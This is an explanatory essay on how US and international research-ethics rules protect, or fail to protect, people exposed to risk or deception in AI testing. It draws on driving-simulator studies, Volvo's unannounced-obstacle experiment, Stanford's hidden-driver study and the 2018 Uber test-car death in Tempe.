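# When human participants in AI testing are exposed to risk or deception

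## Research-ethics rules and the tests they cover

Developers and researchers test many AI systems on people. They put drivers in simulators, run automated cars on public roads, pay people to provoke chatbots into harmful output, and show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Some of these tests carry a risk of injury or distress, and others work only if participants misunderstand what is going on. In the United States, participants' protection depends largely on who runs the test. A university lab that wants to mislead twenty volunteers about a chatbot normally needs approval from a research ethics board, which reviews studies on people before they start, but a company can change the same chatbot for millions of users and measure how they respond without needing a board's approval.

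### The Belmont principles

The American rules began with medicine. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to set out ethical principles for research on people. Its members had in mind abuses such as Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers kept effective treatment from poor Black men so that the study could continue. The commission published its Belmont Report in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still hosts the text as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report sets out three principles, each with a practical requirement.

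Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to, such as young children. It requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission leaned towards a demanding standard for information because research volunteers, unlike patients who need treatment anyway, take on risk without having to and may want to know much more before agreeing. Voluntariness rules out threats, as well as rewards so large that they distort a person's judgement.

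The commission defines beneficence as an obligation to avoid harm and to get the most benefit for the least risk. In practice, researchers must assess risks and benefits systematically. They should ask whether they need human subjects at all, reduce the risks to those the objective requires, and show that the benefits justify the remaining risks. Benefits to society can sometimes justify a risk to someone who gains nothing personally, as long as the researchers protect that person's rights.

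Justice concerns who carries the burden of research, so it requires researchers to select participants fairly. They should not choose a group because its members are easy to reach or manipulate, or place a study's risks on people who are unlikely to benefit from its results.

Deception fits badly with the first of these principles, since misled people cannot weigh what they are agreeing to. The commission still allowed what it called incomplete disclosure if the study truly needs it, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate. Researchers may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. The commission also told them to distinguish research that disclosure would ruin from research where disclosure "would simply inconvenience the investigator". That distinction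 seems hard to apply honestly.

Researchers have an incentive to claim that disclosure would ruin a study when it would only be inconvenient. A psychologist measuring whether people notice that they are talking to a machine cannot tell them beforehand, but a firm that merely finds it tedious to notify its users could still do so.

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and why, which gives them a chance to object. It cannot undo an injury, and researchers can do it only if they know who took part and can reach them.

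The commission also distinguished research, which tests a hypothesis to produce general knowledge, from practice, which aims solely to help a particular patient or client. It said that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. A product experiment fits neither category well. It tests a hypothesis, but often for the firm's private use, and it may aim to raise revenue as much as to help the user. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", which arguably includes large tests on the public, and left the problem to a successor body.

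The best-known international code is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' organisations, first adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. The new version uses "participants" instead of "subjects" and calls on everyone involved in medical research, physicians or not, to follow it. The association's summary, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*, lists scientific rigour and a considered distribution of benefits, risks and burdens among its themes. The provisions that matter most for risky or deceptive tests are that ethics committees must have the right to monitor and suspend a study, and that researchers must reconsider or stop a study once its risks outweigh its benefits. The declaration covers only medical research, so it could apply to a trial of a therapy chatbot but would not apply to a test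 of a recommendation feed.

### The Common Rule

The Belmont principles became the foundation of a US regulation known as the Common Rule. Federal departments first published it in 1991 and have significantly revised it once, in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Three definitions in the regulation, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), settle most questions about what it covers:

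- Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition expressly includes testing and evaluation.
- A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which is a fair description of altering someone's news feed.
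- Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort, in both probability and size, is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.

The daily-life baseline is hard to apply to AI tests because daily life already includes driving and encountering manipulative content online. A researcher could therefore argue that quite a lot of danger is ordinary. A review board has to decide whether the test adds to that danger.

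Under American law, an institutional review board must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are nonscientific, and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest do not take part in the review. The board checks that the researchers have minimised risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are selected fairly, and that consent is properly obtained. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. University officials may block an approved study, but they may not overrule a rejection.

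The board can send someone to observe a study while it is running, and can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from the board's requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. Subjects may also leave at any time without penalty. When weighing a study's risks, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying its findings. A board reviewing an experiment on AI persuasion would weigh the harm to the people in it, but not the chance that a political campaign later copies the technique.

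### Waivers, exemptions and deception

A board may let researchers skip consent altogether, or let them alter it by leaving out some of the usual information, such as the real purpose of the study. For a general waiver or alteration of this kind, it must find and document that:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
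3. If the study uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers could not practicably do the work with material stripped of identities.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information after taking part.

The minimal-risk condition rules out this route for any test with a serious chance of injury, however useful the result. The regulation covers debriefing by requiring that people be informed afterwards "whenever appropriate", which leaves a board some discretion to omit it. The practicability condition is also slightly less strict than the commission's requirement that concealment be truly necessary.

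Some studies need no waiver because the Common Rule exempts them from most of its requirements. The most relevant exemption here covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game or solving puzzles under different noise conditions would qualify. Researchers may collect data only through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording. They must also do at least one of three things: record the data without readily identifiable links to the subjects, show that disclosure would not reasonably put subjects at legal risk or damage their finances, jobs, education or reputation, or undergo a limited board review of privacy.

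A study that deceives its subjects qualifies for this exemption only if they agree beforehand to take part, knowing that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose or misled about it. If the lab with twenty volunteers tells them "we will mislead you about part of this study" and they accept, a short and harmless chatbot conversation could be exempt from full review. A study that records braking and steering would have more trouble qualifying, since those data are neither responses nor recordings in the ordinary sense.

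### Why most company tests fall outside

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that department has adopted the rule. A firm that pays for tests of its own chatbot usually has no such federal involvement. Companies are not automatically exempt, however, because the regulation counts private entities as institutions. A car maker running a simulator study on a federal grant could well have to comply.

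Institutions can also apply the rule to research it would not otherwise cover. A university that takes federal research money gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rule. According to an older notice, Relias Media's *New SACHRP members announced*, American institutions could choose to extend that assurance to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. University policies can have the same effect, so a professor's privately funded experiment may go before a review board when an identical one at a technology firm does not.

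The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations on consent and review boards for clinical studies of the medical products it oversees, and they apply even to privately funded studies. A firm testing diagnostic software on patients may therefore need a board's review, while a firm testing a companion chatbot on lonely users normally would not.

Whether the rule covers a test also depends on the test's purpose. Suppose a company gives half its users a more flattering chatbot to see whether they stay longer. If it only wants to decide which version to ship, it can argue that it is not seeking generalizable knowledge and so is not doing research as the rule defines it. That argument is much weaker if the company designs the same test to support a scientific paper about flattery. Even then, the rule would not apply without a federal link or a commitment by the company to follow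 it.

It is reasonable to limit which tests need ethics review, because firms change software constantly and no committee could usefully vet every new button. But a limit based on funding and purpose ignores how dangerous a test is, and users face the same risk whether or not an engineer plans to publish. Debate over which A/B tests, if any, should be reviewed began in earnest with Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. Lawmakers have since addressed parts of this gap in coverage in the EU's AI Act and the proposed US DETOUR Act.

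### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent federal activity has done little to bring company tests under review. HHS ended its outside advisory committee on human research protections on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. The committee's recent work had included guidance on AI in human-subjects research, according to Mondaq's *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*. The closure did not change the text of the Common Rule, but it removed a body that had been working out how to apply the rule to AI.

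In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed open questions about the Common Rule, including whether it should cover people whose identifiable private information developers reuse to build AI applications, and whether it protects them adequately. Another is whether AI has made it too easy to re-identify data that the rule treats as anonymous. The Service also noted that the FDA had never finalised its 2022 proposal to bring its own regulations closer to the Common Rule.

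HHS then announced a package of clinical-trial reforms in June 2026. Most of them are non-binding proposals, draft guidance and pilots, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026). HHS plans to hold roundtables on reforming review boards and to require that a single board review each multi-site study under FDA rules. These changes could speed up medical trials but would not affect ordinary product experiments.

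A revision of the Common Rule itself may follow. In a critical commentary, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reported that HHS had listed a forthcoming rule that would revisit what counts as undue influence on vulnerable subjects. The *Federal Public Policy Briefings* from PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, also covered possible revisions to the Common Rule in 2026. Listing a rule does not change the requirements until HHS completes the rulemaking.

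### What AI researchers report

Plenty of AI research takes place in universities, where ethics boards are common, but readers often can't tell from a published paper whether one was involved. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, surveyed recent papers from two leading AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, for *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023). In about 12% of the AAAI papers and 6% of the NeurIPS papers, the researchers indicated that they had collected original data from people. Fewer than one in four of those papers gave details of ethical review, informed consent or participants' pay.

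Some of those researchers may have had ethics approval and not mentioned it, in which case the only fault is in their reporting. The figures also date from 2023, and conference practice may have changed since. They exclude unpublished company tests, about which outsiders know even less. A year later, regulators were still working through the basics. *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), from the HHS Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), records a federal workshop session on the challenges of applying the Belmont Report and the Common Rule to AI.

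### Participants, workers and bystanders

The research rules are written for participants, the people researchers enrol in a study, do something to and observe. Users whom a company randomly assigns to a new version of a chatbot are in much the same position, because the company intervenes in their surroundings and studies their behaviour. But they sign no consent form, no ethics board reviews the test, and they often don't know it is under way.

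Workers who carry out tests often fall outside the definition of a human subject, even though some may face real danger or distress. A safety operator watches an automated test car and takes control when needed. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. In both cases, the engineers are usually collecting information about the car or the model, not the worker. Protection for these workers comes mostly from employment contracts and workplace-safety law. Their consent is also harder to trust, because an employer can dismiss someone who refuses. The Belmont Report warns about this kind of pressure from people in authority who can impose sanctions. If a researcher surveys red-teamers about their stress, however, the red-teamers become subjects of that survey.

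Bystanders are people exposed to a test who neither enrolled in it nor work on it, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car. The Belmont commission recognised that research can affect families and society at large, but the approval criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations require boards to minimise and justify only risks "to subjects". Boards must also have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others", which can cover bystanders. That duty applies only to research the rule covers, and only after something has gone wrong. Consent does little to protect bystanders, since a test driver cannot ask everyone on the pavement. Their safety depends on how the developer runs the test and on whoever has the authority to allow it on the road.

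## Deception in driving simulators, on test tracks and with staged driverless cars

Partly automated cars depend on a driver who can step in when the software reaches its limits. Some systems issue a takeover request, an alert telling the driver to resume control within a set time. Others may give no alert, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Researchers mostly want to know how well unprepared drivers manage this, but a driver who knows that the automation will fail in ten minutes will probably sit with both hands on the wheel and wait for it. Researchers therefore often hide the planned failure from participants.

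Expectations seem to change how people drive. Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, found that drivers in a virtual simulation braked more slowly but kept to their lane more precisely when their expectations about distractions proved wrong. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), another simulator study, found that drivers supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed responded to hazards significantly later than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision.

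The more reliable an automated system is, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to take over, which human-factors researchers call an irony of automation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that people are also bad at watching continuously for something that rarely happens. They apply this warning to professional safety operators as well as ordinary drivers, and the operator in the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe in 2018 was not paying attention.

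### A simulator session from screening to debriefing

A series of University of Iowa studies, funded by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), follows most of the usual steps. According to NHTSA's filing for federal clearance, *Human Interaction with Driving Automation Systems*, the researchers planned to recruit 300 people for three studies. Volunteers begin with an online questionnaire about their driving, health and medication. Those who qualify get the consent form by email and go through it with a researcher when they arrive.

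NHTSA's *Informed Consent Document* (2025), the form for the third study, states that the purpose is to examine how people interact with driving automation in mixed traffic. The visit lasts about two and a half hours and pays $36 an hour, and participants can stop at any time. They watch a slide presentation about the simulator and the automation, then take a practice drive of about 20 minutes. Anyone who feels too ill afterwards does not continue. During the main drive, which lasts 35 to 40 minutes, participants deal with emails while the automation drives. The drive includes four test events, and participants rate their trust in the automation after each one.

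The consent form doesn't mention the main variable, which is how cautiously the automation handles danger. The researchers randomly assign each driver to a risky, moderate or conservative version. A driver who knew about the risky version would presumably watch it more closely, which would spoil the comparison. The slides do warn participants that the system is the researchers' own interpretation of one that may or may not be on the road. After the drive, a researcher tells each participant about the system they used and repeats that warning.

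In other studies, the driver spends about half an hour with automation that works perfectly, then meets a single unannounced hazard or takeover request. Some requests combine several signals. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of people waking from sleep, the reclined seat moved upright, a red steering-wheel symbol appeared and a voice told the driver to take over within 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, and the car stopped if the time ran out. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the literature suggests that eight to ten seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover.

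*Highly automated driving* (2025), a takeover study with 118 recruits, excluded five people from its final analysis because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included swerving into the emergency lane, losing control and not responding at all. Participants had given written consent and could withdraw at any time, but they did not know the hypotheses. Keeping hypotheses from participants is about the mildest form of withholding, and it is hard to see how it could have harmed anyone here.

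### Sickness, distress and misplaced trust

The most common harm in a simulator is simulator sickness, which feels much like motion sickness and has little to do with deception. The Iowa consent form describes it as usually mild to moderate, with uneasiness, warmth or eyestrain that typically passes 10 to 15 minutes after the drive. A researcher rides with the participant, who can quit immediately. Staff decide when someone who feels ill may leave, arrange transport if necessary, and call 24 hours later if the effects were more than slight.

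These precautions are sensible, but the form gives no figure for how often people become ill, and simulator sickness is common. In *Information, assessment, or decision* (2025), 5 of 34 participants (15%) dropped out because of it, as did 13 of 45 (29%) in *Confident but incomplete* (2026). The rate was highest in *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* (2026), which followed people with chronic pain. Sickness stopped 22 of the 44 participants from finishing their first test drive. It was more common in the control group (14 of 21) than among those starting medical marijuana (8 of 23), though the difference was not statistically significant.

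The Iowa researchers also expected dropouts, and planned to recruit 60 people for the third study to finish with 48. Rates vary with the equipment and the participants, so nobody could promise a volunteer an exact figure. A range would still be more useful than the statement that "some individuals" feel uncomfortable, and disclosing it would not give away any surprise.

Distress is a harder problem because the researchers may be hiding its cause. Someone who has lost a relative in a road accident might agree to try a simulator but refuse if they knew it might stage a crash. The Iowa form lists sickness, loss of confidentiality and unforeseen risks, but not fright or upset. Researchers could say that a drive may include alarming traffic situations without revealing when or how. That would make participants a little more watchful, but it seems worth it to let vulnerable people stay away.

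Participants may also come to trust the automation in their own cars too much, because trust seems to grow with experience of highly automated driving and a simulated system may perform better than any they can buy. The Iowa debriefing addresses this risk. Driving skill can also suffer. In simulator studies, drivers responded later and made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation, and longer periods seem to make this worse. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues wrote in *Automation Aftereffects* that it was unknown how far those findings applied to real roads, and they tested 17 people partly to find out.

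A simple precaution is to keep participants from driving straight afterwards. A University of Iowa consent form for another study at the same institute barred participants from driving, cycling or walking home, and offered $70 towards transport. This keeps anyone unfit to drive off the road that day, but it would not correct excessive trust in automation that lasts for weeks.

### Volvo's unannounced obstacle

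Deceiving participants raises harder questions in a real car than in a simulator, where a collision cannot injure anyone. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 Volvo employees behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. They excluded anyone who developed driving automation or worked as a test driver. They told participants the purpose was to evaluate drivers' experiences of autonomous driving, and every participant signed a consent form. A regional ethics board had approved the research.

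The car followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic on the track. For 30 minutes the automation kept its speed and distance almost perfectly. Then the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. Drivers could glimpse the object several seconds earlier, before the lead car blocked their view again.

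The team ran three experiments, giving drivers progressively more information:

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | The car can drive the whole route, but supervise it | The car braked automatically; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise | 5 drivers hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | A 30-minute class, which covered the system's failure to detect objects on the road | 16 drivers hit the bag or the balloon car |

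In the first experiment, drivers quickly lost attention. More than a third looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch, and the longest lapse lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the car had stopped itself, the researchers asked this driver to press the brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake.

The next two experiments added reminders to watch the road, and half of the drivers in the third also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders made people look ahead much more, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed, even though they were looking at the obstacle. Keeping hands on the wheel made no significant difference. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the problem or had realised too late that it wouldn't.

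In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings of the same 76 drivers and found that only drivers who reported high trust had crashed, and that some of them never touched the wheel. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have been using the ratings to explain their behaviour to themselves. A few of those who crashed in the second experiment said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the bag probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They were right, so the crash rate may not carry over to a public road.

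The physical protection was good. The obstacles were soft, the track was empty, and a safety driver sat in the back seat. After an interview, the researchers disclosed the full purpose and asked participants not to tell colleagues until later. The choice of participants is more questionable. In the 2018 study, the participants and all the researchers worked for Volvo, and an employee may find it hard to refuse a company request or complain about the experience. Excluding people who worked on automation made scientific sense but did not remove that pressure.

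### The ghost driver at Stanford

Volvo's attention reminders involved a second, smaller deception. They looked automatic, but a test leader in the back seat triggered them by hand while watching a video of the driver's face. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study, because a hidden person does what participants believe a machine is doing. The method lets them test a system before anyone has built it.

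Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, used deception to study how pedestrians and cyclists would treat a car with no driver. California law at the time required a human operator in the driver's seat of any self-driving test car, so the Stanford researchers hid a driver inside a car-seat costume made of wire mesh, papier-mâché and an ordinary seat cover. He looked out through thin black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The team fitted fake sensors to the car, a Volkswagen e-Golf, and put "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers on its bonnet and doors.

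The researchers drove the car on the Stanford campus on three days in the winter of 2015. At the first site, a car park exit crossed a busy pavement where pedestrians had right of way. A coordinator radioed the driver how fast a pedestrian was approaching, so that the car would arrive just as that person was about to cross. The second site was a roundabout full of cyclists. Cameras recorded 67 people encountering the car, 49 at the crossing and 18 at the roundabout.

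On the first day, the driver behaved cautiously. On the second day, he approached faster, braked later, stopped completely, and then briefly moved forward as the pedestrian was about to cross. The team wanted to imitate a self-driving car with unreliable pedestrian detection.

Of the 30 people who gave interviews, 26 thought the car was driving itself and 24 had noticed that it seemed to have no driver. People generally crossed in front of it as they would with any other car, although some hesitated when it crept forward. Two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it. The creeping upset one interviewee, and others mentioned feeling uneasy or wanting to be sure that the car wouldn't hit them. Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians could manage without special signals from a driverless car, but noted that people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually comfortable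 with the technology.

Nobody agreed to take part beforehand. Stanford's research compliance office had approved the procedures, and the researchers justified filming without notice by saying that the site was publicly accessible. Interviewers explained the study's purpose afterwards, but only to people who agreed to stop. Some pedestrians were in too much of a hurry, and the cyclists were moving too fast to stop safely. The researchers analysed the footage of everyone, but showed it in meetings and publications only with the person's consent.

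Up to 37 people may therefore never have learned that they were in an experiment. Even in the interviews, interviewers kept up part of the pretence by asking whether "the fact that the car was autonomous" had influenced the person's behaviour. Rothenbücher and colleagues do not report whether or when they told people about the man in the seat. Some passers-by had also posted about the car on social media, and any debriefing was unlikely to reach their friends there.

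### Riders who knew the risks

In a study that Virginia Tech designed for NHTSA, volunteers would summon automated vehicles with an app and take three short rides on a closed test track. Before agreeing, they would read Virginia Tech's *Information Sheet for Participants In Research Involving Human Subjects*, which lists the risks of a crash at up to 35 mph and of hard braking, and gives the maximum force expected. One experimenter would monitor the automation and be able to stop every vehicle, another would watch the track for wild animals, and the session would end if it rained. The sheet also explains that insurance covers up to $2 million per accident in a university vehicle but does not cover participants hurt outside one.

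In NHTSA's *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*, the main goals are to learn which seats people choose and where they would try to start a ride without a seat belt. The information sheet would tell volunteers that the study concerned new technology and their interaction with automated vehicles. It would leave out the main goals because knowing them would affect where people sat and whether they buckled up. The sheet still requires riders to wear a belt, so they would know how to stay safe.

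Riders can leave at any time. NHTSA promised the full $90 to anyone who withdrew, while the information sheet offers payment only for the time completed. NHTSA's terms protect the right to withdraw better, because a frightened rider loses no money by leaving.

### Is the deception brief, harmless and necessary?

Researchers can defend these studies by arguing that the deception is short, does no harm and produces knowledge they could not get otherwise. This defense seems right for most simulator work. The participant has agreed to be in a study, can stop it, and hears the truth within a couple of hours. The participant is also sitting in a stationary room, so the deception adds little risk beyond the possible distress of a staged crash.

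The claim that deception is necessary needs more care, because researchers may hide more than they have to. In Volvo's third experiment, drivers took a class on what the car could not detect, and 27% still crashed, compared with 31% of drivers who had only read the manual. The groups were small and the conditions differed, so the comparison is weak evidence. But it suggests that researchers can be honest about a system's weaknesses and still surprise participants, as long as they don't reveal when the problem will occur. That makes the vaguer instructions in the first experiment harder to justify, although the researchers wanted a baseline and had programmed the car to brake.

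The Stanford study could not have answered its main question with pedestrians who knew about the hidden driver. That justifies the costume, but the creeping car needs a separate justification. The study's primary purpose was to show that the method worked, and cautious driving could have shown that. The researchers could reply that the sudden restarts produced their most informative results, because that was when people hesitated and looked for a driver, but they got those results by unsettling people who had not agreed to take any risk.

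A startled pedestrian might have stumbled or stepped back into the path of a bicycle, though the risk was probably small. Nothing in the published results suggests that anyone was hurt. The driver had practised each route in the costume, and a trained human was arguably safer than the self-driving prototypes of the day. The team timed the car to meet each pedestrian, so those encounters would not have happened without the study. This weakens the argument, which a review board might make, that the risk was no greater than in daily life because drivers edge into crossings all the time.

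Although they looked like bystanders, these pedestrians were human subjects, because the researchers intervened in their surroundings and recorded the result. Unlike participants in a simulator, they could not use a subject's most basic protection, the right to withdraw, because they did not know they were in a study. Two people came closest to withdrawing by walking around the car, but the researchers analysed their footage too. A board may waive advance consent for minimal-risk research, but the case for a waiver would be stronger if the team had given everyone a way to find out about the study afterwards and have their recording deleted, perhaps through signs on the far side of the crossing.

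### What openness costs in realism

In some recent studies, researchers told participants more. In *The arousal paradox*, participants knew when they were allowed to sleep and that the car might ask them to take over. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), 42 people practised takeovers before the simulated drives. Such disclosure suits research on how quickly a person can wake up, or which features of a road scene slow a driver's reaction. It is much less suitable for studying complacency, because drivers who have practised takeovers expect to have to take over.

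Virtual environments avoid physical danger, and researchers can still surprise people in them, as Massironi and colleagues did by violating participants' expectations about distractions. But participants lose the sense that a mistake matters. Rothenbücher and colleagues chose a real street over a virtual-reality headset because they wanted to see how people behave in their natural surroundings. Real equipment doesn't guarantee natural behavior, though. The Volvo drivers sat in a real car but knew they were in a study, with two researchers behind them, and Victor and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not match ordinary driving.

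Letting people leave easily also reduces the amount of usable data. *Visuomotor coordination on the road* (2026) drew on a year-long museum exhibition in Bonn, where 2,840 visitors consented in writing to a driving experiment. They could leave without giving a reason, and the experiment ended if they showed signs of motion sickness. Only 284 of them finished the full drive in the conditions under study with usable eye-tracking data. Losses on that scale are manageable in a museum, where new visitors keep arriving, but not in a laboratory that pays 60 people by the hour.

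Pedestrian researchers can now also watch people meet real driverless cars, without staging anything. In comments on the Iowa plan, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety noted that Waymo was already running automated ride-hailing services in Phoenix and San Francisco. Researchers who observe these cars cannot control what they do and may have to wait a long time for one to make a mistake, so those who want to study rare failures or a design that does not exist yet will still be tempted to use hidden drivers.

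## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage, and from phone records. It published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

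Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lights. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, at a spot with signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. Tests later found methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement.

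### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. The software then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
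| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around, so a one-second braking delay begins |
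| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to watch for them and operators encountered them routinely.

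The braking delay was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a change in braking more abrupt than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

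After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within Uber's limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alarm therefore came only a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not.

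Her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

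### How Uber came to rely on one person

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse. However, a British research centre's track test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow significantly.

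Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. That person had to look away from the road to make notes, and had no colleague to notice if their attention drifted.

The company was also trying to cover as many miles as possible. In Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), former employees recall leaders telling them to "crush miles". By late 2017, Uber was reporting 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that solo driving was normally for more mature software and that his colleagues were very uneasy about the change. Uber said cost was not a factor.

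The test cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because checks were so rare, other violations probably went unnoticed. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award in late 2017. One supervisor told Wired that managers had not wanted operators to feel spied on.

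Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also covered that role. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in each car. He also wrote that some operators seemed poorly trained and that a much smaller fleet would have fewer accidents.

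Arizona did little to make up for these weaknesses. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to get a testing permit. Within hours, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly invited Uber to his state. Under his executive orders, a developer with an operator in the car did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

Each of Uber's choices had a technical or operational reason, but together they left Vasquez as the only effective protection for anyone endangered by a software error.

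### Who was held responsible

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms.

The criminal case took over five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed it to Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons, so the decision is hard to assess. She also thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The case then went back to Maricopa County.

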